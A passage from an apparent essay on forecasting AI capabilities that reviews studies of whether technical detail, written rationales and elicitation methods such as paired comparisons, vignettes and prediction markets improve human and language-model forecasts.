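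If technical detail doesn't improve human forecasts, it is hard to tell whether the detail is useless or whether people can't make use of it. Liu and colleagues found that design features improved a statistical model's predictions about AI systems, which is some evidence that the detail is useful. Their finding doesn't show whether experts can get the same benefit from reading about those features.

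### How detail can make a forecast worse

An expert who attends to a weak cue usually attends less to a strong one. This is called *dilution*, and it happened to the basketball fans. Suppose a forecast from coarse features has a correlation of 0.80 with the actual scores, and the expert adjusts each forecast for some technical detail. If the detail has no predictive value and her adjustments vary half as much as the coarse forecasts do, the correlation falls to 0.8 / √(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.72. To keep the correlation at 0.80, her adjustments would need a correlation of about 0.31 with the part of the scores that the coarse features miss. If they vary only a fifth as much as the coarse forecasts, about 0.13 is enough. She therefore risks little by making a small adjustment for an uncertain detail, but needs good evidence to make a large one.

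Extra detail also makes people too confident, which worsens probability forecasts even when accuracy doesn't fall. If each of Oskamp's readers had used the group's average confidence as the probability that an answer was right, their Brier score would have worsened from about 0.20 after the first part of the case history to 0.26 after the fourth, although slightly more of their answers were right at the end. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) found overconfidence in eight experiments on judgements that combine several cues, so the problem isn't limited to Oskamp's case.

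Technical detail can also give a forecaster a plausible story to support a prediction. If she reads that a company cleaned its training data, changed the architecture and hired a famous researcher, she can explain why the new model will be excellent, but she could probably use the same facts to explain why it will be disappointing. Once she prefers one explanation, she may read further details as support for it.

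Research on sports betting suggests that concentrating on detail can by itself make predictions less accurate. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* describes work by Suk and colleagues, who had some people bet on which team would win and others on the exact score. Those who bet on the score were worse at picking the winner. They thought more about details such as defence and coaching, while the others relied on overall impressions. Scientific American reports that experts beat novices, but that experts too were better at picking winners when they bet on the winner than when they bet on the score. The experiments varied the question rather than the information, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of reading a longer report.

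### Language models predicting small experiments

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) varied the technical detail they gave language models before asking for a forecast. They used eight tasks from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive program. The tasks included recognising dog breeds, detecting toxic comments and predicting New York taxi fares.

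For each task, Bansal and colleagues started with a program that scored near the middle of the public leaderboard. A language model proposed four changes to it and carried them out, then proposed two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. Three models did this on every task, proposing 288 changes in total. Bansal and colleagues excluded 19 because a run failed or a forecast was unusable, and analysed the remaining 269.

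Half of the requests were for ideas that would improve the score, and half were for ideas that would worsen it but that a competent researcher might still propose. The proposers' ideas often didn't have the requested effect. Only 52 per cent of Kimi K3's ideas for improving the score did so, and 27 per cent of its ideas for worsening the score improved it instead.

Five models then forecast the result of each idea. They saw the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the lines of code added or removed. Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of changes on that task. In the table, *R*² is the squared correlation between forecast and actual changes, so a value of 0.49 means a correlation of 0.70.

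| Forecasting model | *R*² | Correct direction | Forecast change per unit of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

The figures for direction are less impressive than they look, because half the ideas were meant to fail. Someone who knew only whether each idea was meant to fail could have predicted the direction correctly about 74 per cent of the time. The forecasters weren't told this, but they may have recognised some of the deliberately bad ideas. In ordinary research, where people try to propose only good ideas, the direction might be harder to predict.

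Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an *R*² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. Each task has only about 34 ideas, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

### How much the added detail helped

Bansal and colleagues tested forecasters with three amounts of information: the idea alone, the idea and the code change, or both of these plus a description of the data and its first 20 rows. The three strongest models were less accurate without the code change. Adding the data helped only Opus 5.5. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did about equally well in all three conditions. Most of the differences were small enough to be noise. The only clear exception was Opus 5.5's total improvement from seeing the idea alone to seeing everything.

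Even in the idea-only condition, the models saw the complete current program and its score, so the experiment only compares a lot of technical detail with slightly less. Testing whether technical detail is better than coarse features would require forecasts made from little more than the type of task and the current score.

The code change may have added little because the idea already specified most of it. To test how much the implementer mattered, Bansal and colleagues had Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement its own ideas and the other's on three tasks. For 58 of the 66 ideas, the two implementations scored within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, including 25 with identical scores. In most of the other eight, the idea left important choices open or one implementation went wrong. An expert who knows precisely what an experiment will change may therefore gain little from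 reading the code, at least for experiments this small.

More reasoning also helped the strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, *R*² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The increase clearly exceeded the noise for GPT-6 Astra and nearly did for Opus 5.5. *R*² hardly changed for the two weaker models. If the benefit of information depends on how much work a forecaster puts into using it, an experiment that gives everyone the same short time will underestimate how much detail can improve forecasts.

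Two of the ideas show that detail can both help and mislead forecasters. One task was to predict whether a person who asked strangers online for a free pizza would get one. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that showed whether the giver's username was known. A known giver suggests that somebody gave a pizza, so a forecaster who noticed this could predict a large effect. Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, close to the actual 2.75, while Kimi K3 forecast a decline. In a task on dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps a program from fitting its training data too closely. Opus 5.5 forecast a decline of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by 1.00.

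### Do the models underestimate large changes?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models systematically underestimate how much an idea will change the score. When the score improved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically forecast an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations, and Kimi K3 about 0.5.

This would be true even of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, unless she could predict everything. The largest changes are usually large partly because of things nobody could have foreseen, including luck in training, and a sensible forecaster leaves these out. If a forecaster is calibrated, the last column of the table should equal her *R*². Opus 5.5 has an *R*² of 0.49, but its figure in that column is 0.61, so its forecasts vary too much rather than too little.

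Dividing *R*² by the figure in the last column gives the average actual change for each unit of forecast change, which is about 0.8 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Kimi K3. When these models forecast a big effect, the actual effect is on average smaller than forecast. A researcher who uses their forecasts should therefore shrink them, although Bansal and colleagues report underestimation, which seems to suggest the opposite.

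### Predicting scores from a description of the test

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, studied details of the test rather than the system. Their data set, EVALCAST (PRECOG in earlier versions), contains 2,290 scores that GPT-4 or GPT-4o got in published papers. Each score comes with a description of the test's task, data, marking method and prompt that leaves out the name of the test's data set. Every score comes from one of these two models, so the system's type and scale can't explain much of the variation.

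On papers from 2025, GPT-5 was off by an average of 14.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average score every time. The descriptions therefore contain useful information, though perhaps less than this gap suggests, because the language model that wrote them was shown the score to help it find the right result. An audit of 60 descriptions found no scores in the text, but that model could still have described a test as harder because it had seen that the result was poor.

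We don't know which parts of the description made the forecasts more accurate, because Park and colleagues did not remove them one at a time. They varied only the number of answer options, rewriting 50 descriptions with 2, 4, 5, 10 or 20 options. GPT-5's forecasts fell by 15.6 points on average as the number rose. There were no actual scores for the rewritten tests, so this shows that GPT-5 responds to the number of options but not whether it responds by the right amount. Park and colleagues attributed 34 of the 100 largest errors to relying too much on the score expected from random guessing. The number of options seems to be a useful cue that GPT-5 sometimes weights too heavily.

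They also let the forecasters search for related papers but blocked the source papers. GPT-5's average error fell from 14.7 to 14.0, but the error of a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 19.6 to 20.8. On average, GPT-5 searched about three times per question and Qwen3-32B less than once. Wen and colleagues' improvement from using whole papers instead of abstracts also suggests that added detail can help. Documents that report the results of similar experiments may be the most useful. Bansal and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wang and colleagues in which records of past experiments improved language models' forecasts of new ones.

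### Would human experts benefit in the same way?

In both studies the stronger models gained from extra information and the weaker ones gained little or got worse. The stronger models' gains may not carry over to AI experts, even though experts know a lot. A language model can read a whole program and compare every line with the proposed change in a few minutes, while people get tired, skip things and forget what they read on the first page. Slovic's handicappers knew a great deal about racing and still became less consistent as they were given more variables.

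Language models may also have been trained on material about the problem. Bansal and colleagues used old public competitions, and people often publish solutions to these. More of the code or data could help a model recall something from its training, which would improve its forecast without any understanding of why the change works. An expert might recognise a famous competition but is unlikely to remember hundreds of solutions to it.

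Experts may have an advantage in other ways. Someone who works at an AI company may know that a certain method failed there last year, which no language model could have learned from public text. She could then learn more from a line in a technical report than a model does. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues also had to finish within 15 minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether people or models can use technical detail to predict the result of a training run that takes months.

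In these studies, the only direct comparison with people is a small pilot by Park and colleagues. Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each forecast 20 scores from the same descriptions, spending two or three minutes on each. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.40 with the actual scores and an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. GPT-5 did better on the same questions. The students could predict scores from the descriptions to some extent, but they all saw the full versions, so they might have done as well with a single sentence about each test.

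## Can forecasters say what their judgements rest on?

Asking AI experts for written reasons, as forecasting exercises often do, is the simplest way to find out whether they use technical detail, but their answers can be inaccurate. An expert who says that a model's architecture persuaded her may have extrapolated from its scale, and thought of the architecture only when she had to explain herself. Experts may also cite only scale when they have noticed something about the training method that they can't put into words.

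Asking forecasters for their reasons could also make their forecasts worse. Evidence that people misreport their reasons doesn't show that this happens, because someone can explain a good forecast incorrectly without making it less accurate.

### Explanations given afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best, and they chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

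In another experiment, which was closer to forecasting, sixty students guessed how people had behaved, on average, in three psychology experiments. Some of the students first learned how one participant had behaved. This strongly influenced their guesses about some experiments and had no effect on others, yet they reported relying on it moderately every time. Forecasters who see a current figure before they answer, as members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel often do, may be equally unable to say how much it influenced them.

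Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, rather than by consulting a memory of how they made it. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application, varying five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. A second group, the observers, never saw the application and guessed how such facts would influence someone. The table gives correlations across the five facts.

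| Rating | Participants' reports and actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants described their intelligence ratings accurately, but the observers did just as well (0.98). Everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence, so participants could give that explanation without introspection. AI researchers also share beliefs about what ought to matter. If a colleague who has never seen an expert's forecasts could explain them the same way the expert does, the explanation is evidence of what the field believes but little evidence of how the expert reached her forecasts.

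These experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Each correlation in the table is based on only five facts, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.11 runs from about −0.86 to 0.90. The comparison also uses group averages, which can't show whether a participant who cared more than most about attractiveness knew that she did. Critics who reanalysed the data argued that the participants had some access to their own reasons.

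The experiments are more convincing as evidence that people can use information without noticing it. In a 1931 study by Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to grasp both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of turning it into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. When he also gave people a useless hint, they credited that one instead. An AI researcher could similarly pick up a useful clue from a technical report and then attribute her forecast to a more obvious part of it.

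### Stated weights and fitted weights

A more systematic check is to fit a regression to a judge's past judgements, as in judgemental bootstrapping, and compare the fitted weights with the weights she says she gives each cue. In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed such studies, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, and reported serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that almost all of the studies also found some agreement.

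They doubted that the agreement came from self-knowledge, because clinicians and stockbrokers learn in training how much each indicator should count. To test this, they proposed asking judges for their weights before they see any cases, or asking what weights the average colleague uses. A judge's account of her own judgements shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than these substitutes.

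*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison of this kind and found self-reports much more accurate. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. On average, their stated weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

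Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, who saw all of another person's choices and earned money for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers knew something about their weights that the observers did not infer from common sense or the choices. The choosers were less good at saying how they had combined the attributes than at describing their weights. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the right method out of six, compared with 17 per cent by guessing.

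The older studies may have understated self-knowledge by assuming that everyone uses a weighted sum of all the attributes. In these experiments only 40 per cent of people did, and the others took shortcuts such as ignoring most attributes. The participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's participants were usually asked about it only afterwards. The results surprised even specialists, as 147 decision scientists had predicted a mean correlation of 0.44 for homes, and senior faculty had predicted 0.32.

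A person choosing a film consults her own preferences, so this doesn't show that an AI expert could describe the basis of a forecast equally well. The method is also harder to apply to AI systems. The researchers could vary the nine attributes of a home as they liked, but in real AI systems compute, release date, developer and training methods tend to change together. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 across the systems an expert has judged, the standard error of each fitted weight is about 2.3 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated features. If an expert says that she relies on architecture but the regression puts the weight on compute, the regression could be wrong.

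### Can giving reasons make a judgement worse?

The best-known evidence that giving reasons can make judgements worse comes from a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down the reasons that are easiest to express and then adjust their opinion to fit them.

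This is a large effect from a small experiment, and agreement with expert tasters is not quite the same as accuracy. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) used real outcomes, asking self-described basketball experts to predict tournament games. Those who first analysed their reasons picked fewer winners than those who did not.

If the same thing happens in AI forecasting, it could do the most harm to how experts weigh technical detail. It is easier to write a paragraph about a new architecture than about a vague sense that a company is good at cleaning its data. Yet Liu and colleagues found that data features predicted performance better than architecture did. An expert who has to justify her forecast might therefore give more weight to architecture, even though it is less useful.

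In a related effect called *verbal overshadowing*, describing a face can make people worse at recognising it. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and had some of them describe the robber's face. Those people were about 25 percentage points less likely than the others to pick him out of a line-up. In 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment. Describing the face right after the video reduced correct identifications by only 4 points, but describing it 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, reduced them by 16. An earlier meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham found a small average effect, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.12.

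Verbal overshadowing is thus a real effect, but its size depends heavily on the procedure. It is also only a loose analogy for forecasting, because a description of a face leaves out most of what makes the face recognisable. But a forecast of a benchmark score depends largely on things people can write down without much loss, such as the last score and the date.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

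Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports by distinguishing thinking aloud from explaining. Thinking aloud only requires people to voice their thoughts as they occur, while explaining those thoughts makes them search for causes and connections they might otherwise have ignored. Ericsson and Simon expected explaining to change how people think, but expected thinking aloud to do little more than slow them down.

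Their position is partly compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's, although Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, took the dispute as typical of the polarised debate about introspection. Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied explanations that people gave seconds or minutes after a judgement. They accepted that their experiments did not rule out accurate reports from people who were coached or interrupted mid-thought.

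A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best supports the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining. In 94 comparisons with people who worked in silence, thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), while explaining improved it on average. Giving reasons seems to help with problems that need careful steps and to hurt when a good impression is hard to put into words. AI forecasts probably involve both kinds of judgement. Forecasters benefit from writing out the arithmetic when they estimate how much compute a company can afford in two years, but giving reasons may not help them judge whether a research idea seems promising.

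There is little direct evidence from AI forecasting. The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues all had to write reasons, so they can't be compared with experts who didn't. Language models gained from training on outcomes alone in that study and from longer reasoning in the one by Bansal and colleagues, but these results can't settle the question for people.

### What accurate forecasters write

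Even if a written rationale is a poor record of how someone reached a forecast, it can still help to identify good forecasters. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, analysed explanations from geopolitical tournaments in two studies, one of 485 forecasters recruited online and one of a four-year tournament that included superforecasters. They used software to score each text for certain features and compared the scores with the writers' accuracy. (The figures here are from the manuscript version.)

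Two features stood out, the use of *comparison classes* and *dialectical complexity*. A comparison class is a set of similar past cases that suggests how often something happens. On whether North Korea would soon launch a medium-range missile, one forecaster used a comparison class by noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, while another wrote instead about the North Korean leader's need for attention. Dialectical complexity is high when a writer weighs considerations that point in different directions. The correlation between using comparison classes and accuracy was 0.18 in the first study and 0.32 in the second. For dialectical complexity, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.28.

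A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10 per cent of the differences in accuracy, so a good rationale is only a modest sign of a good forecaster. Good rationales may not cause the accuracy either. Superforecasters worked in teams, wrote more and answered more questions, and any of these could explain part of the correlation.

Rewarding forecasters for their reasons didn't improve their accuracy much. In the tournament's fourth year, the organisers judged some forecasters on how well their rationales followed a set of guidelines. Among trained forecasters working alone, those judged this way wrote an average of 62 words per rationale, compared with 46 for the others, but they were no more accurate. A regression across all four years estimates the gain from judging rationales at 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for working in a team.

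The same study offers another reason to be careful with self-report. Forecasters could tick a box to say that they had used a comparison class. How often they ticked it had a correlation of only 0.29 with how often the software found one in their text. Some of this disagreement is probably due to errors in the software, whose scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings. Even so, the software's scores predicted forecasters' accuracy better than the ticked boxes did (0.33 compared with 0.15).

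If these results carry over to AI, they favour coarse features over technical detail. A comparison class for a new language model is a list of earlier models of similar scale, and a forecaster can use that list without knowing how the models work. However, the tournaments mostly covered politics and economics, where few questions had technical answers.

### Finding mistakes

Written reasons also help other people find and correct a forecaster's mistakes. Some superforecasters, for example, seem to have been unaware of Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark in 2022. A low forecast alone could reflect either ignorance of that result or a considered view that progress would stop. If the written reasons give the old record as the current one, a better-informed reader can see the error and correct it. Steinhardt's written list of expected improvements also let him check later what he had overlooked.

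Forecasters' reasons can also show that they have understood a question differently. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the average answer for "rapid", 23 per cent, as the experts' probability of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a forum post, objected that these are different quantities. A member who answers 23 per cent might think there is a 23 per cent chance that everyone will call progress rapid. Or she might be sure that progress will be moderate, but expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. Only her explanation would show which she meant.

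Good explanations take time, which forecasters rarely have in tournaments. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* reports that some forecasters spent longer preparing a talk about one forecast than on a typical question in a tournament with large prizes. Nearly all tournaments have more than 30 questions, partly because organisers need that many to identify the best forecasters. Rationales written in a hurry may therefore leave out much of what the forecasters know.

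### When to trust a judgement without reasons

If an expert can't explain a forecast, its credibility depends on how she could have learned to make it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) says that the environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and that the person must have had a chance to learn its regularities, which usually takes many attempts with prompt and clear feedback. Kahneman came from a tradition that studies the errors of intuition and Klein from one that studies skilled professionals at work, so their agreement makes these conditions somewhat more credible. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) describes a similar consensus across the field. The expert's own confidence can't replace these conditions, because people can feel sure without having learned anything.

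Small AI experiments come closest to meeting these conditions. Many finish within hours and produce a clear score. A researcher who runs three a week sees about 150 results a year, enough to develop a sense of which changes help. But she may learn less if she doesn't commit to a prediction first, because it is easy to feel afterwards that she expected the result. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on outcomes, and its success suggests that such results contain regularities that experts without comparable practice may miss.

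Large training runs offer much less opportunity to develop reliable intuition than small ones. A researcher may see one or two a year, and the data, hardware and methods all change between them. Forecasts of AI capabilities in 2030 are even harder to learn from, because the first feedback arrives years later, when the field may work differently. An engineer's hunch that a small run will fail therefore deserves more trust than her hunch about the best system five years from now, even if she is equally confident in both.

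Frequent feedback isn't enough to improve a judgement if it is about something else. The programmers in METR's first trial could tell long tasks from short ones, but even afterwards they wrongly believed that AI had saved them time. They had never seen how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they couldn't correct that belief from experience.

### The panel's written reasons

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has the largest collection of reasons for AI forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of it. In a later survey in November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters who agreed on the direction of AI's effects often disagreed deeply about why. Some thought high company valuations and the rapid construction of data centres were signs of a bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring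 more people.

The similar numbers are mostly group medians, so the evidence does not fully support the claim, sometimes made, that members give the same numbers for opposite reasons. For example, the median forecast for the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 was 92 gigawatts among experts, 86 among superforecasters and 83 among the public. Individuals differed much more. According to Murphy and colleagues, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

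The pattern does show that one can't infer a forecaster's view of AI from her number. Suppose two members both forecast 92 gigawatts, but one expects companies to build too much and then stop, while the other expects demand to keep growing. Averaging their answers would hide this disagreement, which matters a great deal for 2035.

This pattern doesn't show whether the reasons produced the numbers. Both members may have reasoned carefully from their different beliefs and happened to reach the same figure. They may instead have started from the 2024 figure of 36 gigawatts, raised it by an amount that felt right, and then explained the result with what they already believed about AI. The pattern also doesn't show whether technical knowledge matters, because the disagreement was about investment and business, and the experts were not choosing between architecture and scale as explanations.

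Further questions could help distinguish these possibilities. If the first member bases her forecast on a bubble, she should expect more idle data centres in 2030 than the second member does, and she should lower her forecast more on hearing that investors have lost money. If they also give the same answers to these questions, the bubble probably had little influence on her original forecast.

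## How can judgements be elicited without asking for reasons?

An expert's answers to further questions can show what her forecast depends on, even if she couldn't explain it herself. Researchers can also ask only for judgements, such as which of two systems will do better, how likely an event is, or what another forecaster will say, and infer her beliefs from the pattern of her answers. This avoids relying on people's accounts of their own reasons, which are often inaccurate, but the inference can go wrong in other ways.

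### Choosing between two systems

Most experts find it easier to say which of two systems will score higher than to forecast either score. To combine many such choices, statisticians use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength *s* and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_i-s_j))}$$

Here *P* is the probability that an expert picks system *i* over system *j*. It is one half when the strengths are equal and approaches 1 as *i*'s strength increases relative to *j*'s. A computer finds the strengths that make the experts' choices most probable.

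Suppose ten experts compare three unreleased models. Seven expect A to outscore B, and six expect B to outscore C. Under the formula, the gap between two models' strengths is the logarithm of the odds, so A is ln(7/3) = 0.85 above B, and B is ln(6/4) = 0.41 above C. Adding these gaps puts A about 1.25 above C, so 78 per cent of experts should choose A over C. If only half do, a single scale can't describe their judgements. They may be comparing A with B on training data but A with C on training method.

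The strengths rank the models but do not predict benchmark scores. Researchers can get a numerical forecast by including released models in the comparisons. An expert who expects a new model to beat one that scored 70 per cent and lose to one that scored 75 has forecast a score between the two.

The strengths are also a poor measure of how confident the experts are. If all ten experts thought that A had a 55 per cent chance of beating B, all ten would choose A, and the estimated gap between the two strengths would be infinite. The same problem arises with a single expert who always answers consistently, because her choices show only the order of the options and not the distances between them.

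Paired comparisons are especially useful for testing technical knowledge because researchers can choose the pairs. If both systems in a pair have the same type, scale, date and developer, an expert can't use coarse features to choose between them and needs other knowledge to do better than chance.

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked AI systems by the research proposals they write. In more than 6,000 comparisons, 105 computer science researchers judged pairs of proposals without knowing which systems had written them, and the Bradley–Terry model converted these judgements into ratings. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 was rated 1,099.5 on its own and 1,276.5 when it worked inside a research program called AI-Researcher. On the standard Elo scale, this gap means that researchers would prefer the second version's proposal about 73 per cent of the time.

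Researchers who judged the same pair agreed about overall quality only 56.8 per cent of the time. Yet the ranking of systems hardly changed when Chen and colleagues recalculated it from random halves of the researchers (an average rank correlation of 0.98). Averaging removes much of the noise in individual choices, but it can't remove a mistaken opinion that most researchers share. The researchers also judged written proposals, so their votes don't show whether the preferred ideas would have worked.

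### Varying the description of a system

In a *factorial vignette* study, researchers write short descriptions of invented cases, vary several features independently, and ask an expert to judge each case. A regression on the judgements then estimates how much weight the expert gives each feature. This is the regression used in judgemental bootstrapping, applied to invented cases. With real AI systems, the weights are hard to separate because compute, date and methods tend to change together.

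Suppose an expert reads descriptions of eight imaginary models and forecasts each model's score on a programming benchmark. The descriptions vary two coarse features, the model's type and training compute, and one technical detail, the share of code in its training data.

| Type | Training compute (operations) | Forecast with 5% code | Forecast with 20% code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 10<sup>25</sup> | 40 | 44 |
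| Ordinary language model | 10<sup>26</sup> | 52 | 56 |
| Reasoning model | 10<sup>25</sup> | 60 | 62 |
| Reasoning model | 10<sup>26</sup> | 70 | 76 |

Her average forecast is 67 for the reasoning models and 48 for the others, so she adds 19 points for type. The same subtraction gives 12 points for a tenfold increase in compute and 4 points for the additional code. Adding these weights to 40 reproduces every forecast to within a point. Type accounts for about 69 per cent of the variation in her forecasts, compute for 28 per cent and code for 3 per cent.

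These percentages depend on the range of each feature. If compute varied a hundredfold and she added 12 points for each tenfold increase, code's share would fall below 2 per cent, although she would still add 4 points for it. Reporting the points is therefore safer than reporting the percentages.

The weights show what influences the expert's forecasts, which may differ from what makes them accurate. If real models with more code score 10 points higher, she gives code too little weight, but if they score no higher, the 4 points she adds for it make her forecasts worse. The eight forecasts can't show which is true, because none of the eight models exists. Park and colleagues faced the same limit when they rewrote test descriptions for GPT-5.

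Varying features independently also produces unrealistic systems, such as a reasoning model from 2019 or a model from a tiny company with the world's largest training run. Experts have no experience of such systems, so their forecasts may be little more than guesses. Researchers can drop these combinations, but then the features become correlated again, which makes the estimated weights less precise.

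Experts may also fill in what a description leaves out. If it mentions only a large amount of compute, an expert may assume the model is recent and from a leading company, and the estimated weight for compute will include the effect of these assumptions. Stating the same date and developer in every description prevents this. A harder problem is that experts pay more attention to a detail when it is one of only three things that change. An expert who notices the share of code in such a description might overlook it in a hundred-page technical report.

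### Bare probabilities

To find out how sure an expert is, researchers can ask for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule, because choices and weights don't show this directly.

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players see a question, such as what the capital of France is, and enter a probability between 0 and 1 that GPT-4 would answer it correctly. Carlini had the impression that most people who spoke confidently about the abilities of language models did not know what current models could do. The questions concern GPT-4 as it was at launch, and Carlini warns on the page that the game, which he made in August 2023, is very old by the standards of language models.

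Every question in the game is about GPT-4, so knowing the model's type and scale doesn't help a player tell which questions it will get wrong. Understanding how language models process text might help, but so might using GPT-4 every day. A high score would therefore show that a player knows the model's abilities, but not how she learned them.

Choosing good questions matters as much as scoring the answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a useful test of a question, which is whether a forecaster who does more research should expect to arrive at a different forecast. A question about a coin toss fails completely. A question about the future price of bitcoin is slightly better, because a forecaster can work out a probability from option prices, but further research adds little. A question about the top score on a well-known benchmark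 may be similar, because a forecaster can extend the trend line and learn little from further research.

Scoring AI forecasts can be expensive if each outcome requires a training run. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only some chance that the organisers will check a forecast. Researchers could therefore collect forecasts for 100 proposed experiments, then run and score ten chosen at random.

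The way organisers convert scores into prizes can remove the incentive to report honestly. Suppose everyone in a contest believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance, and only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. If the others all report 70 per cent, someone who reports 71 per cent will win whenever the event happens. Paying each person according to her own score avoids this, but even then a forecaster who dislikes risk may move her answers towards 50 per cent.

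Probabilities given without reasons are also easy to combine. *Kairosis* (2024) analysed 650 Metaculus questions, with an average of 893 forecasts each. Individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better), while the median forecast on each question averaged 0.138. Part of this improvement comes from the arithmetic of averaging. If two people forecast 0.5 and 0.9 for an event that happens, their Brier scores average 0.13, but their average forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. A group median can therefore beat most of its members' forecasts even if none of them knows much, so it should also be tested against a forecast based on coarse features.

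### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 55 cents and Ben thinks the event has a 70 per cent chance, he expects to gain 15 cents by buying one. His purchases push the price up until it reaches his estimate, he runs out of money or other people's selling stops the rise. The price then serves as a rough estimate of the event's probability, and traders don't have to give reasons for their trades.

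The market gives more influence to people who bet more, which helps if they know more and hurts if they are merely rich or overconfident. The price also doesn't show what the traders knew. It might rise because an engineer understood a technical report or because an employee had seen the result. Either trade could make the price more accurate, but only the engineer's would be evidence that technical detail helps.

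Prediction markets work badly for events far in the future. If a contract that pays out in nine years costs 90 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 95, she expects to earn less than 6 per cent over the whole period. She could earn more from a savings account, so she may not buy the contract, and the price may stay wrong.

Markets on what will happen *if* someone does something have another weakness, which *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with face masks. A forecaster may expect more COVID-19 deaths if a government makes masks compulsory, even though she believes masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose the rule when the disease is spreading fast. Similarly, if developers reserve a certain training method for their largest models, traders may expect a model trained with it to score higher only because the model is likely to be large.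 The difference between the price if the method is used and the price if it isn't would then partly measure scale.

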